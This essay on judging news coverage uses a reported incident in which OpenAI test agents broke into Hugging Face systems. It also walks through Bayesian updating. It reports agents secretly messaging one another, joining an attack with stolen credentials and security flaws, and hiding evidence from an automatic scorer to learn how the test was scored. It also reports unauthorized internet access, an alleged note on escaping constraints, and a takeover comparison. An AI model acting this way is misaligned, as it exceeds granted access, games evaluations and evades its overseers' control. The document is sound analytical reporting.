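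Hugging Face had described the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and had told law enforcement. It didn't yet know whose agents they were.

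The victim had reported the break-in to the police before OpenAI told the story, which is strong evidence that OpenAI did not make it up. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes social media users who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. OpenAI may have hoped to benefit from how it told the story, but that is different from inventing the attack.

Hugging Face has its own interests. Its business depends on openly available AI models, and it emphasized in its disclosure that commercial models had refused to help analyze the attack while an open one had helped. A hacked company may also prefer to describe its attacker as extraordinary rather than admit to a common weakness in its defenses.

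By late July, Hugging Face had published 23 pages about the incident, while OpenAI had added a seven-bullet update, according to Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) lists several corrections to Hugging Face's account, including changes to how long the attack had lasted and what the datasets contained. On July 30, Hugging Face softened its wording about test answers, referring instead to apparent connections. By then, the simpler story that agents had broken in and stolen an answer key had been in the news for more than a week.

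### Look for an independent assessment

On August 26, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI.

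Their findings made the incident look worse in some ways. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their instructions were to solve each task by one specific method, so it was no longer plausible that they had simply done as they were told. Many joined despite noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

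Other findings were more reassuring. The agents had mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored, and their attempts to hide evidence were aimed at an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI published a fuller account the same day. The Decoder had reported that at least a week passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote OpenAI's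 technical report as saying that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's summary says they "should have", a stronger admission.

The outside investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and gave the researchers six days in its offices. They couldn't question the main model involved. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model's analysis contained errors and that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

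Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". The New York Times reported his remark in an article that The Indian Express republished as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The remark is more credible because he was describing the limits of his own organization's work. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found those limits even more frightening than the new details.

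Official investigators could in principle demand records that OpenAI didn't want to share. But when The National asked in July whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the incident, the FBI declined to comment and the White House's cybersecurity office hadn't replied by publication.

### Read the best skeptic and the best worried expert

Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur who compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, told Mounk it was "completely false" to say the agents broke out. He blamed a badly designed test and said talk of a breakout diverted attention from the people responsible. He also objected to the image of a thousand cyber experts conspiring, because the agents were copies of one program running in parallel. But he accepts that such products can be dangerous and need proper controls.

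Kaplan is right that OpenAI's test environment failed, but "broke out" is also a fair description because the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It also made little difference to Hugging Face whether hundreds of attackers were different programs or copies of the same one.

According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but speaks for himself. The two main escalations missing were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large differences, but the comparison is useful because it helps readers see what to look for in the next incident.

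Kaplan and Christiano both accept that the agents entered another company's systems, and they disagree mainly about what this implies. Some of OpenAI's later tests support Kaplan's emphasis on controls. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software setup of its public chatbot, the model's tendency to attack computer systems during the hacking test fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. These results don't address Christiano's worry about more capable systems whose training has taught them to cheat without getting caught.

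Skeptical reports need the same checking as frightening ones, and the weaker ones are easier to find. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a retelling of an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that OpenAI's engineers watched the model exploit a weakness and chose not to intervene. OpenAI says that one team noticed the unauthorized activity in May, but that those handling a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's account describes a serious human failure, but not a decision to knowingly let an attack continue.

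In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) reasonably complains that commentators accepted the industry's story too quickly. But he also denies that the agents were "hacking", although both companies documented that the agents used stolen credentials and security flaws to enter private systems.

An accurate, reassuring quotation can still be attached to the wrong event. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes the Georgetown researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer as saying that "the front door was left open". He was talking about some of the accounts on other services, not the break-in at Hugging Face.

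### Note what remains unknown

After the August reports, a reader's list of unknowns might have included these questions:

- Was the behavior part of a wider pattern?
- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How exactly did training produce the behavior?

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate any of them. OpenAI partly answered the third, reporting that cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model.

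Representative Suhas Subramanyam told the Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. It is therefore safer to call it the "first known" incident of its kind than the "first".

Some alarming details belong on the list of unknowns until someone confirms them. Platformer quotes a Reuters report in which anonymous sources said an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were related to the Hugging Face attack.

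### What each kind of source is good for

| Source | Good for | Interests to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What happened on the company's own systems | Avoiding blame while making its products look powerful |
| Independent evaluators | Checking a company's account against its records | Needing companies to grant access again |
| Official bodies | Obtaining evidence that companies would rather keep private | Political pressure and official secrecy |
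| Researchers | Explaining whether a result is new and how it might have arisen | Their own theories, funding and ties to companies |
| Campaign groups | Asking who is accountable and what rules are missing | Winning support for policies they already favor |
| Critics | Finding loaded words and missing context | Defending positions they have taken in public |
| Journalists | Questioning people and comparing their accounts | Deadlines and competition for readers |

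Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighborhood. The comparison rightly puts responsibility on the company, and also supports the stronger regulation his organization wants. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that companies' storytelling works partly because journalists on deadline have to be fast.

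Good outlets disclose their conflicts of interest. Platformer's columnist told readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and the Times noted that it is suing OpenAI. An admission against a source's own interest, such as OpenAI's disclosure that it missed signs in May, is usually more believable than a boast.

### How far one report should move a belief

Suppose a reader agrees with Ruth Hallam that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction this century. The reader then learns about the Hugging Face incident and judges that such an incident was twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

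Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what she knew beforehand, the danger is real in 50 and absent in 950. If the incident happens in 40 percent of the dangerous worlds and 20 percent of the safe ones, it happens in 20 dangerous worlds and 190 safe ones, or 210 in total. She now knows she lives in one of those 210, so the probability that the danger is real is 20 ÷ 210, or about 9.5 percent.

The calculation is quicker with odds. Her starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 21, again about 9.5 percent. Her estimate has nearly doubled, but she should still think extinction unlikely. To reach 50 percent, she would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if the danger is real.

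The factor of two is an assumption and may be too high. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reports that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Someone who knew this beforehand had already taken much of the evidence into account. Careless testing could also cause a break-in even in a world where AI never threatens humanity. If the incident was 40 percent likely in a dangerous world and 35 percent likely in a safe one, her estimate should rise only from 5 to 5.7 percent.

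A second article about the same incident adds almost no evidence. Once OpenAI had admitted the break-in, news outlets were going to cover it whether or not AI will ever cause extinction. If the reader mistakenly doubled her odds again for the second article, her estimate would rise to 17 percent. If she kept doubling them for each new article, it would reach 98 percent after ten, although only one incident had taken place.

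A later article can matter if it contains new evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also said their models hacked real-world systems during testing. Those separate events could justify another change in a reader's view. The change should probably be smaller than if the events were fully independent, because the companies build and test their models in similar ways.

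New details can also show that the first change was too large. Suppose the reader doubled her odds after seeing a headline, then learned that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and decided that 1.5 was a better factor than two. She should go back to her original 5 percent and multiply those odds by 1.5, which gives about 7.3 percent.

### When to stop reading

A simple rule is to stop reading when two sources in a row change neither the exact claim nor the list of unknowns. By July 22, someone who had read both companies' statements and one good critic could reasonably have stopped. OpenAI had promised more findings once it finished investigating, and more commentary couldn't supply them. The reader could set a reminder to look for the full report, which is easier on an anxious person than checking for news every night.

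The exception is a report that calls for immediate action. On July 16, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to review recent account activity. Users could take both steps without first deciding what the incident meant for humanity's future.
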